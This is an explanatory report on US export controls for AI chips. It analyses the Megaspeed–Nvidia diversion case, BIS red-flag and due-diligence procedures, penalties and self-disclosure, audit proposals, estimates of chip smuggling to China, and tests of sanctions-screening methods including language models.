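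The seller can then concentrate on the capacity whose users are unknown. Suppose a provider in Seoul has 8,000 H100s at one site. It identifies the tenants using 7,400 of them, none with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and rents the other 600 through a reseller that won't name its customers. Even if one Chinese company used all 600, it would have 9.5 million TPP, below the 12 million limit in the November 2026 rule. If the reseller had 900, the total could reach 14.2 million, and the provider would have to find out who the users were or limit how much any one of them could rent. The seller would also need to check for linked data centres, and the red flag would remain whether the reseller had 600 or 900.

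For a provider of Megaspeed's size, almost all the capacity would have to be accounted for, because a single Chinese tenant could exceed the limit at one site with less than 1% of the fleet. About 760 H100s are enough to reach that limit. By comparison, $4.8 billion would buy about 169,000 GPUs at $28,400 each, the price in the Thai case divided by eight. It would buy about 107,000 at roughly $44,900 each, the price of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025.

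### The no-sell decision and the chips that came later

Teter says he ordered Megaspeed onto the no-sell list after it refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian sites for compliance checks. Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned unopened boxes, which may be part of the same episode. But Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that around August 2026 Teter gave a White House official another reason, the bad publicity surrounding Alice Huang. He may have acted for both reasons, but only the refusal of access is a sign of diversion.

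Teter also testified that he told the chief executive about the decision "right away" and that Nvidia did not tell the US government. The chief executive has said he was not immediately aware of it. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and been told that it didn't. That question is odd if Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, unless it wanted to learn its legal obligations without disclosing that it had stopped.

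Nvidia says the ban is still in force and covers all sales and shipments except parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department has allowed. The 17,544 GB300s from November 2025 were worth about $787 million, far too much for ordinary repairs. They could hardly have been old stock either, since the first GB300 systems reached customers in July 2025. A server maker may have accepted the order before the ban and delivered it afterwards, or a distributor may never have heard about the ban. The import records alone do not show who sold the chips or whether Nvidia knew.

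A no-sell list stops only the seller's own shipments unless the seller's partners have to follow it too. Megaspeed bought many of its chips through server makers, including Aivres, and Nvidia had limited information about those sales. According to Bloomberg, when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had reached Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. By the estimates above, the missing chips were between 30% and 47% of all those Megaspeed bought.

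Megaspeed was also still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, seventeen months into the ban. A small distributor checking a new customer might well take that status as evidence that Nvidia had approved the customer. Nvidia could have prevented this by suspending the partnership when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A distributor can protect itself by asking Nvidia whether a customer is on its no-sell list, instead of relying on partner status.

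### What investigators have shown so far

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The indictment that replaced the March 2026 charges in the Super Micro case on 8 December links the company to the alleged smuggling, but no trial has tested that claim. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List because of the risk that it will become involved in diversion, without proof of a crime.

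Singapore police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people. The servers passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia, and the police want to know whether they then went on to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared. The police say Super Micro gave them limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US authorities for help produced little. Malaysia is investigating Speedmatrix, a local subsidiary of Megaspeed, for possible diversion.

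Bloomberg's report in Free Malaysia Today says two Chinese companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This may be the most concrete claim about chips in China. If it is right, somebody probably broke the export controls, because selling these chips to China requires a licence that BIS has been unwilling to give. But a former executive's link to the site does not prove that the chips passed through Megaspeed.

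Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's December 2025 statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has also said that claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Teter was more cautious in his interview. When asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, he said, "I don't think I know that even today."

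It is hard to know how much these inspections prove. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked additional warehouses holding the missing equipment, but did not say how many chips it found. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, which suggests the earlier checks had not accounted for all of them. A complete list of serial numbers, checked on site by someone Megaspeed did not choose, would be much better evidence than another statement from either company.

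### How much inquiry the orders called for

There is a good case for Nvidia's decision to accept Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. New cloud companies have to buy GPUs before they can earn anything, so a seller that required existing revenue would supply only established firms. Local directors and new holding companies are normal in Singapore. The chips could go there without a licence unless Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, and nobody has shown that it did. Nvidia also didn't know that Megaspeed would later buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

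Teter added that a manufacturer cannot follow its products after a sale. He compared Nvidia's chips to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks used by the militant group ISIS, and said they have no "inherent tracking mechanism". The comparison is fair for a single graphics card on the secondary market, but much less convincing for Nvidia's largest customer in a region. At 10 kilowatts per eight GPUs, the chips Megaspeed bought would need more than 130 megawatts before cooling, even by the lower estimate. That many servers can run only in large data centres, and a seller can call their operators. Nvidia asked to visit the Malaysian sites in 2025, so it evidently thought checks were possible.

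The case against Nvidia is therefore stronger for 2024 than for 2023. In 2023 Megaspeed was a small, obscure applicant, and Nvidia could reasonably have approved a modest first order after asking a few questions about its owners and funding. Over the next year Megaspeed's assets grew about ninetyfold. With each large order, Nvidia could have asked who was paying, which data centres had room for the servers, and who would use them. If it relied on the original review instead, it was selling to a very large customer based on a check done when that customer was small.

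The orders alone would not have shown that the chips were going to China. Other cloud companies also grew very quickly in those years, and many would have looked reckless to a cautious reviewer. But most of them could easily answer doubts by letting the supplier see the machines running. A seller could have required this from the start as a condition of each new batch, when Megaspeed still needed the next shipment and had a strong reason to agree.

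## What a seller should do when a red flag appears

Nvidia says its review of Megaspeed found no red flags. For sellers that do find one, BIS sets out a procedure in six short paragraphs at the head of its general list. A seller should decide whether there are red flags, inquire about them, not self-blind, make sure employees know what to do, reassess all the information, and then either proceed, drop the sale or bring it to BIS. The paragraphs contain no deadlines or forms, so each seller has to work out the details.

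### From the first doubt to a decision

The person who notices a flag may be a salesperson, a finance clerk or a repair technician. They should write down the fact that caught their attention ("the final address is a freight forwarder") and send it to the compliance office, which puts a hold on the order. The hold works best in the warehouse's software, because an email asking people to wait is easy to miss. The factory can keep building standard servers in the meantime, since the seller can sell them to somebody else.

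The current guidance says little about how much inquiry is enough. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a draft that BIS later withdrew, called for an inquiry "reasonable for a party in your circumstances". BIS expected more from a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment than from a distributor of standard goods. The draft suggested going back to the customer, searching public sources and consulting official records. Matching the inquiry to the seller's circumstances is still a sensible way to read the duty. A distributor shipping boxed cards has no network plan to review, but a server maker that has designed a customer's cluster does, and should notice if the plan makes no sense.

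A seller should also word questions so that they don't suggest an acceptable answer. "Why are the servers going to this address?" is better than "Can you confirm that the forwarder is only storing the servers until your data centre is ready?", because the second question contains an explanation that the customer can simply agree with.

The best-known example of self-blinding is telling sales staff not to discuss the end use. BIS also says that a company needs clear procedures for passing what its employees know to responsible senior officials, and that not having them "could be regarded as a form of self-blinding". In a GPU business, examples might include an order form with no space for the installation address, or a rule that compliance reviews only orders above a certain value, if managers know that sales staff split orders to stay below it.

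The senior official then looks at everything the seller has learned, including facts that nobody flagged. In its 2004 draft, BIS described a customer that suddenly changes its delivery instructions. The seller can resolve the flag by establishing that a fire recently damaged the original site. This explanation works because it accounts for the change and the seller can check it. An explanation can raise a new flag, for instance if the replacement site is a mailbox.

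If the concern remains, the seller can refuse the sale, or submit all the relevant information to BIS, normally as a licence application, and wait for a response. An application makes sense when the seller has the facts but can't tell whether BIS would object. The application must include documentary evidence, and concealing a material fact from BIS is prohibited. If the customer won't say who the end user is, the seller has little to put in an application and should refuse the sale. Sellers who are unsure whether something counts as a red flag can call BIS's enforcement or exporter services office.

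### The seven due diligence actions

In its May 2025 chip guidance, BIS lists seven actions that companies should take for new customers and IaaS providers. It gives particular weight to those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. The seller should:

1. Check when the customer was founded, and in particular whether this was after October 2022.
2. Trace the customer's ownership to see whether any party has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
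3. Compare the end user and end use with the customer's line of business.
4. Tell potential customers that the goods are subject to the EAR and which destinations require a licence.
5. Get an end-user certification that covers all the parties and the intended use.
6. Get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run this type of server, ideally confirmed by a visit or an independent auditor.
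7. Find out whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers, and look more closely at those that can.

The notice in the fourth action makes it harder for a customer to claim later that it didn't know the rules. BIS wants sellers to take the fourth and fifth actions before doing any business with a customer, including a domestic one. Sellers who copied the notice from the 2025 guidance should add the five countries from the November 2026 rule.

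### What the end-user certification should contain

BIS does not require a standard form for this, and says its suggestions need not replace a form that already works for the seller. A certification that follows them would contain:

- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale, with a copy of the business licence if the customer is new
- what the customer will do with the chips, such as use them, keep them in stock, resell them to a named company or rent out their computing power
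- the name and address of the end user, if this is not the customer
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the location of the headquarters, or the ultimate parent's headquarters, of both the customer and the end user
- the items and their export control classification numbers, the codes that help determine whether a licence is necessary
- a promise not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction
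- for a cloud provider, a statement that it isn't giving companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to the chips to train AI models
- a promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to later buyers
- the name, title, contact details and signature of the person certifying, with the date

The list omits the payer. Given the ALX case, a seller would be wise to add the payer and its relationship to the customer.

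BIS calls passing the requirements on to later buyers "flow-down". A reseller has to impose the EAR's requirements on its own customer, which must do the same if it resells the chips. This lets a server maker reach companies it has no contract with, but only if every reseller passes the requirements on. The server maker can check the first step by asking the reseller for its customer's signed certification before shipping. Some resellers will resist because they fear losing the customer to the server maker, and they may prefer to show the certification to an outside lawyer who confirms what it contains.

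NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are statements companies make about themselves, and that someone planning to divert goods will not admit it. A certification is still useful because it commits the customer to specific facts the seller can check, and unwillingness to sign can be a red flag. The data centre's statement covers only permission to operate and the type of server, so the seller should also ask how much power the customer has reserved and when the data centre expects the machines.

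### An order for 64 servers

Tarouca Compute is a hypothetical company founded in Lisbon in June 2026. In December it orders 64 eight-GPU H100 servers from an American server maker. At $227,000 each, the price in the Thai case, they cost $14.5 million. The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder near Lisbon airport, and the director mentions that a firm in Luxembourg will pay. Exporting these chips to Portugal generally doesn't require a licence, so the sale looks lawful unless the chips are for someone else.

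The salesperson reports that the company is six months old, the final address belongs to a forwarder and the payer is not the buyer. The compliance officer adds that the company cannot have bought GPUs before October 2022 and has named no installation site, and puts the order on hold. She also calculates that the 512 GPUs in the order need about 640 kilowatts for the servers alone and provide 8.1 million TPP. That TPP total is below the 12 million limit on supplying Chinese companies, but the data centre may already be supplying such companies with other machines.

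| Flag or gap | Question | Answer that would clear it | Answer that would end the sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New company with no earlier purchases | What did the founders do before, and who will run the servers? | The founders have a record in computing that the seller can confirm, and an engineer can explain the system | Nobody can explain what the servers are for |
| Forwarder as the final address, no installation site | Where will the servers run, and why aren't they going straight there? | A data centre confirms the contract, the power and a delivery date | The company won't name a site, or the data centre has never heard of it |
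| Payment by a third party | Who is the payer, and what does it get in return? | A lender or leasing firm has a signed agreement that keeps the servers at the declared site | The payer is the real buyer, and nobody will say who owns it |
| Parent company not yet known | Who owns the company, directly and indirectly? | Records lead to named owners outside D:5 countries and Macau | The company refuses to say, or has a Chinese parent and no licence |
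| Cloud users not yet known | Who will rent the computing power? | The company names its tenants and their parents | The company has a large tenant that it refuses to identify |

The director says he and his partner ran a hosting company for nine years and sold it in 2025. The compliance officer finds the sale in the company register and speaks to the buyer, who confirms it. The register also shows that the two founders own all of Tarouca. Their engineer explains the network without difficulty.

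The director says the servers are going to the forwarder because the company's data hall near Porto won't be ready until 15 January. The compliance officer looks up the data centre's phone number herself, and its manager confirms a contract for 700 kilowatts from that date. This explains the address, but it also makes the forwarder unnecessary. The seller offers to keep the servers and ship them directly to Porto in January, and the director agrees.

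The Luxembourg payer turns out to be a leasing firm owned by a local bank. The lease names the Porto site and forbids moving the servers without the firm's consent. Two Portuguese software companies and a university have reserved 400 of the GPUs. Tarouca promises to get the name of their ultimate parent company from any customers who rent the other 112.

Tarouca signs a new certification that names the payer and lists the data centre as the final consignee. The head of compliance writes down why each flag is resolved and releases 16 servers. The seller ships the other 48 after the data centre has switched on the first 16 and sent back the serial numbers read from the running machines.

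Suppose the data centre had instead said that Tarouca had reserved only 100 kilowatts, which is enough for ten servers. The director might reply that the other 54 are for a second site, which he will announce soon. This may be true, but those servers cost $12.3 million and would have nowhere to run. If everything else checks out, the seller can offer ten now and the rest when a second data centre confirms a contract. An honest buyer has little reason to turn this down, so if the director insists on all 64 by the end of the year, the seller should refuse.

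Or the lease might let the leasing firm move the servers anywhere, and the firm might belong to a holding company in Hong Kong. The payer would then look like the real user, and the sale would probably need a licence. The seller could refuse the sale, or send BIS a licence application with the lease attached and wait for a decision. Finding another payer would not help, because the seller would still know what was in the lease.

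After refusing an order, the seller should keep the file and watch for the same order from another company. It can also report the attempt to BIS, which is the only way to protect competitors that may get the order next.

### Records and penalties

BIS may ask about the Lisbon sale three years later, when the compliance officer may have left the company, so her notes should record whom she called, where she found the number, what the person said and why it resolved the flag. Part 762 of the EAR sets the legal minimum for record-keeping. BIS amended it in November 2026, so older summaries may be out of date. Avellar and Grunewald note that the required records do not include inventory logs of the chips at a site. BIS does require such logs from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves certain operators in advance. A seller that wants serial numbers from any other customer's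 site has to require them in the contract.

Good notes may soon matter more because enforcement could tighten. In *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, Salehi (2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit that found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up. Salehi, a former inspector general, warns that agencies often respond to such findings by tightening enforcement.

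According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The first figure was set in January 2025 and normally rises with inflation each year, but it stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Twice the value is the greater amount for any sale above about $187,000, which includes a single server at $227,000. For the Lisbon order, the maximum would be $29 million, or 20 times the seller's profit on the sale if its margin were 10%. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, and wilful violations can bring criminal penalties in addition to civil ones.

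BIS rarely imposes the maximum penalty, but did so in February 2026 against Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* puts it at $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the sales. The settlement also included audits and a suspended denial order. BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, considers even these maximums too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

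### Disclosing a violation

A seller that stops an order before shipping normally has no violation to report. If a seller learns after shipping that the chips reached a forbidden user, it has to decide whether to make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS, which can reduce the penalty. The main change in recent years, described in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*, is that BIS now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Staying silent can therefore increase the fine if BIS finds out. BIS aims to resolve most disclosures of minor violations within 60 days. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports that BIS wrote the non-disclosure policy and two related policy memos into the EAR in September 2024.

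A company that discloses a violation may still be fined. Exyte, which builds chip factories, disclosed its own violations and still paid $1.5 million. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) treats the case as evidence that prompt disclosure still earns meaningful credit. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government penalises disclosures more aggressively, companies may prefer to deal with violations internally. Both readings are reasonable, but staying silent is riskier for a GPU seller than for most exporters, because its customers, distributors and data centres may all know about the diversion, and any of them could tell BIS first.

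The Justice Department handles criminal cases and has its own disclosure policy. In March 2026, a single department-wide policy replaced the one its National Security Division had used (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). That division had treated export offences as uniquely serious and offered less leniency for disclosing them, so the new policy could make disclosure more attractive. A company that suspects an employee acted wilfully should get legal advice on both agencies' policies before approaching either.

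### When nothing looks odd

Under the general guidance, sellers have "no affirmative duty" to check a customer's statements unless there are red flags or an express requirement in the EAR. But in 2025 BIS said that companies should take the seven actions for new customers, whether or not anything seems wrong. In its November 2026 rule, BIS described such checks as a requirement.

The exception for express requirements is part of the answer. For example, a January 2026 rule on exporting certain chips to China requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the recipient has shown it has sufficient security procedures and that an independent third party tests the product in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter could not certify these things by relying on the customer's word.

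It is less clear whether the November 2026 rule requires due diligence. BIS describes due diligence as part of complying with the new control on data centres, but Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. A seller that knew of no problem because it had not asked could therefore argue that it had not broken any rule.

Saying that it saw no red flags would be a risky defence for a seller, because some of the chip flags apply when the seller does not know something, such as the installation address or where the ultimate parent is headquartered. A seller that has never asked may think an order has no red flags when it already has one or two.

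Lawyers also expect BIS to use the guidance in enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* acknowledges that the 2025 documents are not regulations but says BIS could treat a lack of due diligence as an aggravating factor. Hughes Hubbard (2025) believes BIS is preparing cases based on "awareness of a high probability", the part of the definition of knowledge that is easiest to infer from circumstances.

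The two approaches fit together if the protection begins after the seller has asked the basic questions. For a new customer, the seller should take the seven actions and read the answers. If the answers are complete and plausible, the seller can ship without verifying every statement, though the data centre's confirmation is still worth having for a large order. For a repeat customer in Oslo that wants eight more servers, the seller can repeat the name search and ask whether the site, the owners or the users have changed. This is a modest task for a server maker but a greater burden for a reseller with three employees.

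### The safe harbour that BIS proposed in 2004

A seller that has resolved a red flag can never be sure that BIS would agree. In 2004 BIS proposed to address this with a safe harbour from knowledge-based liability. To qualify, a seller would have to comply with any licence requirements, check the parties against the government's lists, resolve the red flags and, before shipping, send BIS a report of what it had found and how it had dealt with it.

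BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, explain what was missing, tell the seller that it needed a licence, or ask for more time. The seller could not treat silence as approval, but if it telephoned after the reply date and BIS said it didn't intend to respond, that would count as agreement. The seller could not apply for a licence for the same sale while BIS was reviewing the report. The protection would not cover a seller that actually knew about a problem or left relevant facts out of the report.

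The offer came with the broader definition of knowledge described earlier, so exporters would have gained protection but faced a stricter standard. BIS expected little extra cost. It counted 149 businesses that had applied for knowledge-based licences in 2003, of which up to 106 might have been small. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy called for a proper analysis of the effects on small firms in *Advocacy Urges Commerce to Analyze Impacts on Small Exporters* (2004).

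BIS received 18 comments, half of them from associations. According to the Federal Register (2006), some commenters found the safe harbour too complex and lengthy, and several predicted that few firms, if any, would use it. Some thought applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the whole proposal on 18 October 2006 because it would neither clarify companies' responsibilities nor make the rules more effective.

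A safe harbour might appeal more to GPU sellers today, since 45 days is short compared with the months that large orders can take. But BIS would struggle to run it. Almost every serious buyer now triggers the red flags about purchase history, so cautious sellers would report most of their orders, and an already understaffed BIS would have to read the reports.

### Proposals for stricter checks and independent audits

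In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published proposals to give private companies more of this work. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote them, say that exporters' current KYC checks mostly involve collecting documents. In cases that BIS defines as high-risk, their proposals would require the exporter to identify the customer's beneficial owners, directors and sites, and run the names through software that searches for hidden links to restricted companies. The exporter would then certify to BIS that it had resolved any red flags. The main weakness is that software with incomplete or outdated records can miss a carefully hidden owner. BIS might eventually have to accredit the software providers.

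Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing sellers' customer checks. An exporter would have to submit a KYC report from an accredited auditor or software platform for any customer that bought more than a certain number of chips in a year. BIS would automatically compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find missing reports, and officials would review the high-risk cases.

This depends on exporters admitting that a customer has crossed the threshold, and exporters with something to hide may not. Avellar and Grunewald expect the computer comparison to reduce the problem, but it would work poorly for domestic sales, which produce no export records. Hao Global's supplier in North Carolina, for example, could have skipped a report without creating a mismatch. A buyer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its purchases. If the threshold were 500 chips a year, Tarouca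 could buy 256 from each of two sellers, and neither would have to report the sale.

The other IAPS proposal, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, is to check chips after delivery. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a for-profit auditor accredited by BIS. The auditors would mainly make random visits to data centres, count the servers and examine a few closely. BIS could require these audits as a condition of a licence, or offer them as an alternative to one.

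Cost is a weak objection to inspecting AI chips. For every million chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Grunewald estimates that this would cost at most about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for sending a qualified person to a data centre abroad. But even if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would be $25 per chip a year, compared with the estimate's value of about $50,000 per chip.

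The detection rate is less certain. It assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often, which makes sense for finding a random chip, but smugglers could declare small sites, which auditors would visit less often, or present replicas, as Company-1 allegedly did.

The importer would also choose and pay the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient firm, and auditors that found too many problems could lose customers. To address this, Grunewald proposes that BIS approve each audit plan and be able to penalise firms that fail to carry it out. That would catch auditors who skipped visits, but might miss those who made every visit and checked very little. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to importers itself and sending its own inspectors to repeat a few visits. It would need more staff abroad for the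 repeat visits, since it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

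## How well red flags separate diverters from ordinary buyers

Independent audits and stricter customer checks are worth paying for only if red flags pick out the right customers. The table compares how well they did so in eight cases. Cadence and Hao Global have admitted their part, and one man has pleaded guilty in each of the Janford and Super Micro cases. Most of the rest is allegation, and nobody has charged Megaspeed.

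| Case | Families of red flags | Who could see them at the time of sale | Who raised the alarm | How long after the sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cadence's customer in Changsha | Listed parties | Cadence's sales, technical and finance staff | Cadence's American legal team | About five years after the first unlicensed sale |
| ALX Solutions | Payment, delivery, company | Its suppliers, and its bank for the payments | US officials, including customs officers | About two years after the exports allegedly began |
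| Order for invented Thai end users | Delivery | The server seller and the chip manufacturer | The chip manufacturer | About four months after the order, before delivery |
| Megaspeed | Company, rented computing | Nvidia and the server makers | The Commerce Department | Probably within about a year of Nvidia's review |
| Earthmade | Delivery | The server manufacturers | Not published | Arrest 33 months after the January 2024 order |
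| Super Micro's "Company-1" | Business fit, service | Super Micro's sales and compliance staff | Super Micro's compliance staff | While orders were still arriving; no exact date published |
| Janford Realtor | Business fit, payment | Its suppliers, and its bank for the payments | Not published; law enforcement stopped two exports | At most 13 months after the first export |
| Hao Global | Company, delivery | Its supplier in North Carolina | Not published; Commerce agents stopped a shipment | Three months after the first export |

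At least one red flag was visible to someone at the time of each of the eight sales. But as far as the published accounts show, a company raised the alarm in only three cases, and only the Thai order failed before anything shipped. Those who raised the alarm were lawyers, compliance staff or a supplier one step removed from the customer. No account describes a bank raising the alarm, although banks probably handled the suspicious payments in at least two cases.

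### What the known cases leave out

The table contains only buyers who attracted somebody's attention, so it can't show that the flags work and sellers ignore them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable record of honest buyers who gave a forwarder's address or paid through another company. The table would look the same even if half of all honest cloud start-ups did these things, which would make the flags nearly useless.

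The known smugglers may also be clumsier than the undetected ones. A property company that buys GPUs is easier to catch than a cloud company with real engineers, so the table probably exaggerates how visible the flags are. It also errs in the other direction, because a seller that turns away a smuggler has little reason to announce it. Even when a refusal becomes public, researchers may not count it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed current estimate of chip smuggling, leaves out attempts known to have failed.

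Epoch AI, a research group, measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts as more than one. By the end of 2025, public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to about 282,000. Epoch's central estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of all China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One scales up the alleged diversions to account for cases nobody noticed, and gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000.

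The first method depends heavily on the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the top at 60%. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody has measured the share for chips.

Earlier estimates are similar in size. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' reported stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk figure started from the CNAS one and Epoch's grey-market method also draws on it.

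By Epoch's count, Company-1 and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, although Epoch says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. ALX, Hao Global and Janford together make up just over 1%. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, scrutinizing a few very large cloud customers could matter more than catching every suspicious small company.

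Small shipments still deserve some attention. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the records. A seller that examined only large orders would miss shipments of this size.

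### Why most flagged orders are honest

Suppose a server maker receives 1,000 orders, 20 of them meant for diversion, and a red flag appears in 70% of the diverted orders and 20% of the honest ones. These figures are invented because the real ones are unknown. The flag appears in 14 diverted orders and 196 honest ones, so only about 7% of the 210 flagged orders are meant for diversion. The next rows add flags with the same rates, assuming each is independent of the others.

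| Orders | Diverted | Honest | Share diverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All orders | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Orders with one particular flag | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| Orders that also have a second flag | 9.8 | 39.2 | 20% |
| Orders that also have a third flag | 6.9 | 7.8 | 47% |

The flag is 3.5 times as common among diverted orders as among honest ones, so each independent flag of the same strength multiplies the odds that an order is diverted by 3.5. The odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 1 to 14 with one flag and 1 to 4 with two.

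A seller that refused every order with the first flag would lose 14 honest customers for each diverter it stopped. If it waited for the second flag, it would lose only four per diverter but miss about half of the diverters. BIS's procedure avoids this choice by treating a flag as a reason to ask questions. Suppose the seller calls the data centre about each of the 210 flagged orders, and the data centre fails to confirm 90% of the diverted orders and 2% of the honest ones (these rates are also invented). That leaves about 13 diverted orders and 4 honest ones unconfirmed, so roughly three-quarters of the unconfirmed orders are diverted.

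The seller would still have missed the six diverted orders that weren't flagged. Since the call does more than the flag to separate diverters from ordinary buyers in this example, it makes sense to call about every large order, flagged or not.

The results also depend on how common diversion is among a seller's own customers. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 3% of the world's AI computing power has been smuggled to China. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American technology companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, and these companies are unlikely to be smuggling it to China. If all the diverted computing power came from the other 29%, about a tenth of that share was diverted.

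With a starting probability of 10%, the same flag would make an order 28% likely to be bad, and two independent flags would make it 58% likely. This calculation is crude because it is based on computing power rather than orders. Still, a distributor that sells mostly to small cloud companies should probably take a flag more seriously than a company that sells mostly to Microsoft and Google.

### Why two flags are often only one

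The second flag in the table is useful because it adds new information, which many real flags don't do. For example, a company founded last spring can't have bought GPUs before October 2022. It probably has little on its website, may use a virtual office, and may have to pay in full because nobody will give it credit. BIS lists each of these as a red flag, but they all follow from the company being new, whether or not its founders are honest.

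In the invented example, suppose that 80% of buyers with the first flag also show the second, among honest buyers and diverters alike. About 11 of the 168 orders with both flags are then diverted, which is still 7%, so the second flag adds no information. A compliance officer who counts five flags on a start-up's order may therefore be counting the same fact five times.

Flags from different sources are more likely to provide separate evidence. A company's age wouldn't explain both a bank record showing an unknown payer and a data centre operator having no knowledge of the customer. Clean results can also share a cause. In the Thai case, a seller that checked the website, investor presentations and accounts could have been relying on the same alleged forger for all three.

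### What researchers have measured

Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced KYC checks as medium in effectiveness, and rate line-of-business checks and export document checks as low. A moderately resourced adversary can defeat a "low" check alone. A "medium" check gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated adversary can get round it. They considered state-linked buyers, companies using shells, and professional brokers. They wrote that the ratings reflect their own judgment "rather than empirical testing".

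The scale measures only how hard a check is to evade, so a check that flagged every honest customer could still score well. The medium rating is for a proposed, stricter version of KYC, so exporters' current checks would presumably score lower.

Some of the higher ratings may also be generous. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections high, but they also describe the alleged staging in the Super Micro case, where one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Epoch mentions another order, for 2,400 chips worth $120 million, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but it still counts those chips as diverted.

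The best measurements of false alarms come from watchlist screening, mostly at banks. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested a name search on 12,200 invented customers, of whom 1,200 were listed people under various spellings. The search raised alerts on about 136 innocent customers per 1,000 screened. A simple rule about dates of birth reduced this to 24. Three language models did better, leaving between 0.6 and 17, but they wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people the search had found.

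Spelling differences caused more misses. The search found every listed person when given the exact name, but only 69% of those with Arabic names when the names were spelled the Turkish way. Chip sellers could face the same problem with Chinese names. They also can't use a date of birth to rule out a false match when the customer is a company, though they can use a registration number in a similar way.

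*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested the matching of organisation names and street addresses, which is closer to what a chip seller does. Raising the similarity threshold in ordinary matching software produced fewer false alarms but missed many more true matches. Large language models cut false alarms by 92% compared with the best conventional method and found 11% more matches. The test pairs came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, and Allen and Hatfield expect conventional methods to do worse on names transliterated from Chinese.

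The test rewarded models for recognising that similar addresses can be different places. Sellers normally want this, but Cadence's customer gave an address on a nonexistent street whose name was two letters away from the real one. A model with accurate street data might have treated the two addresses as different places, or it might have detected that the customer's street didn't exist.

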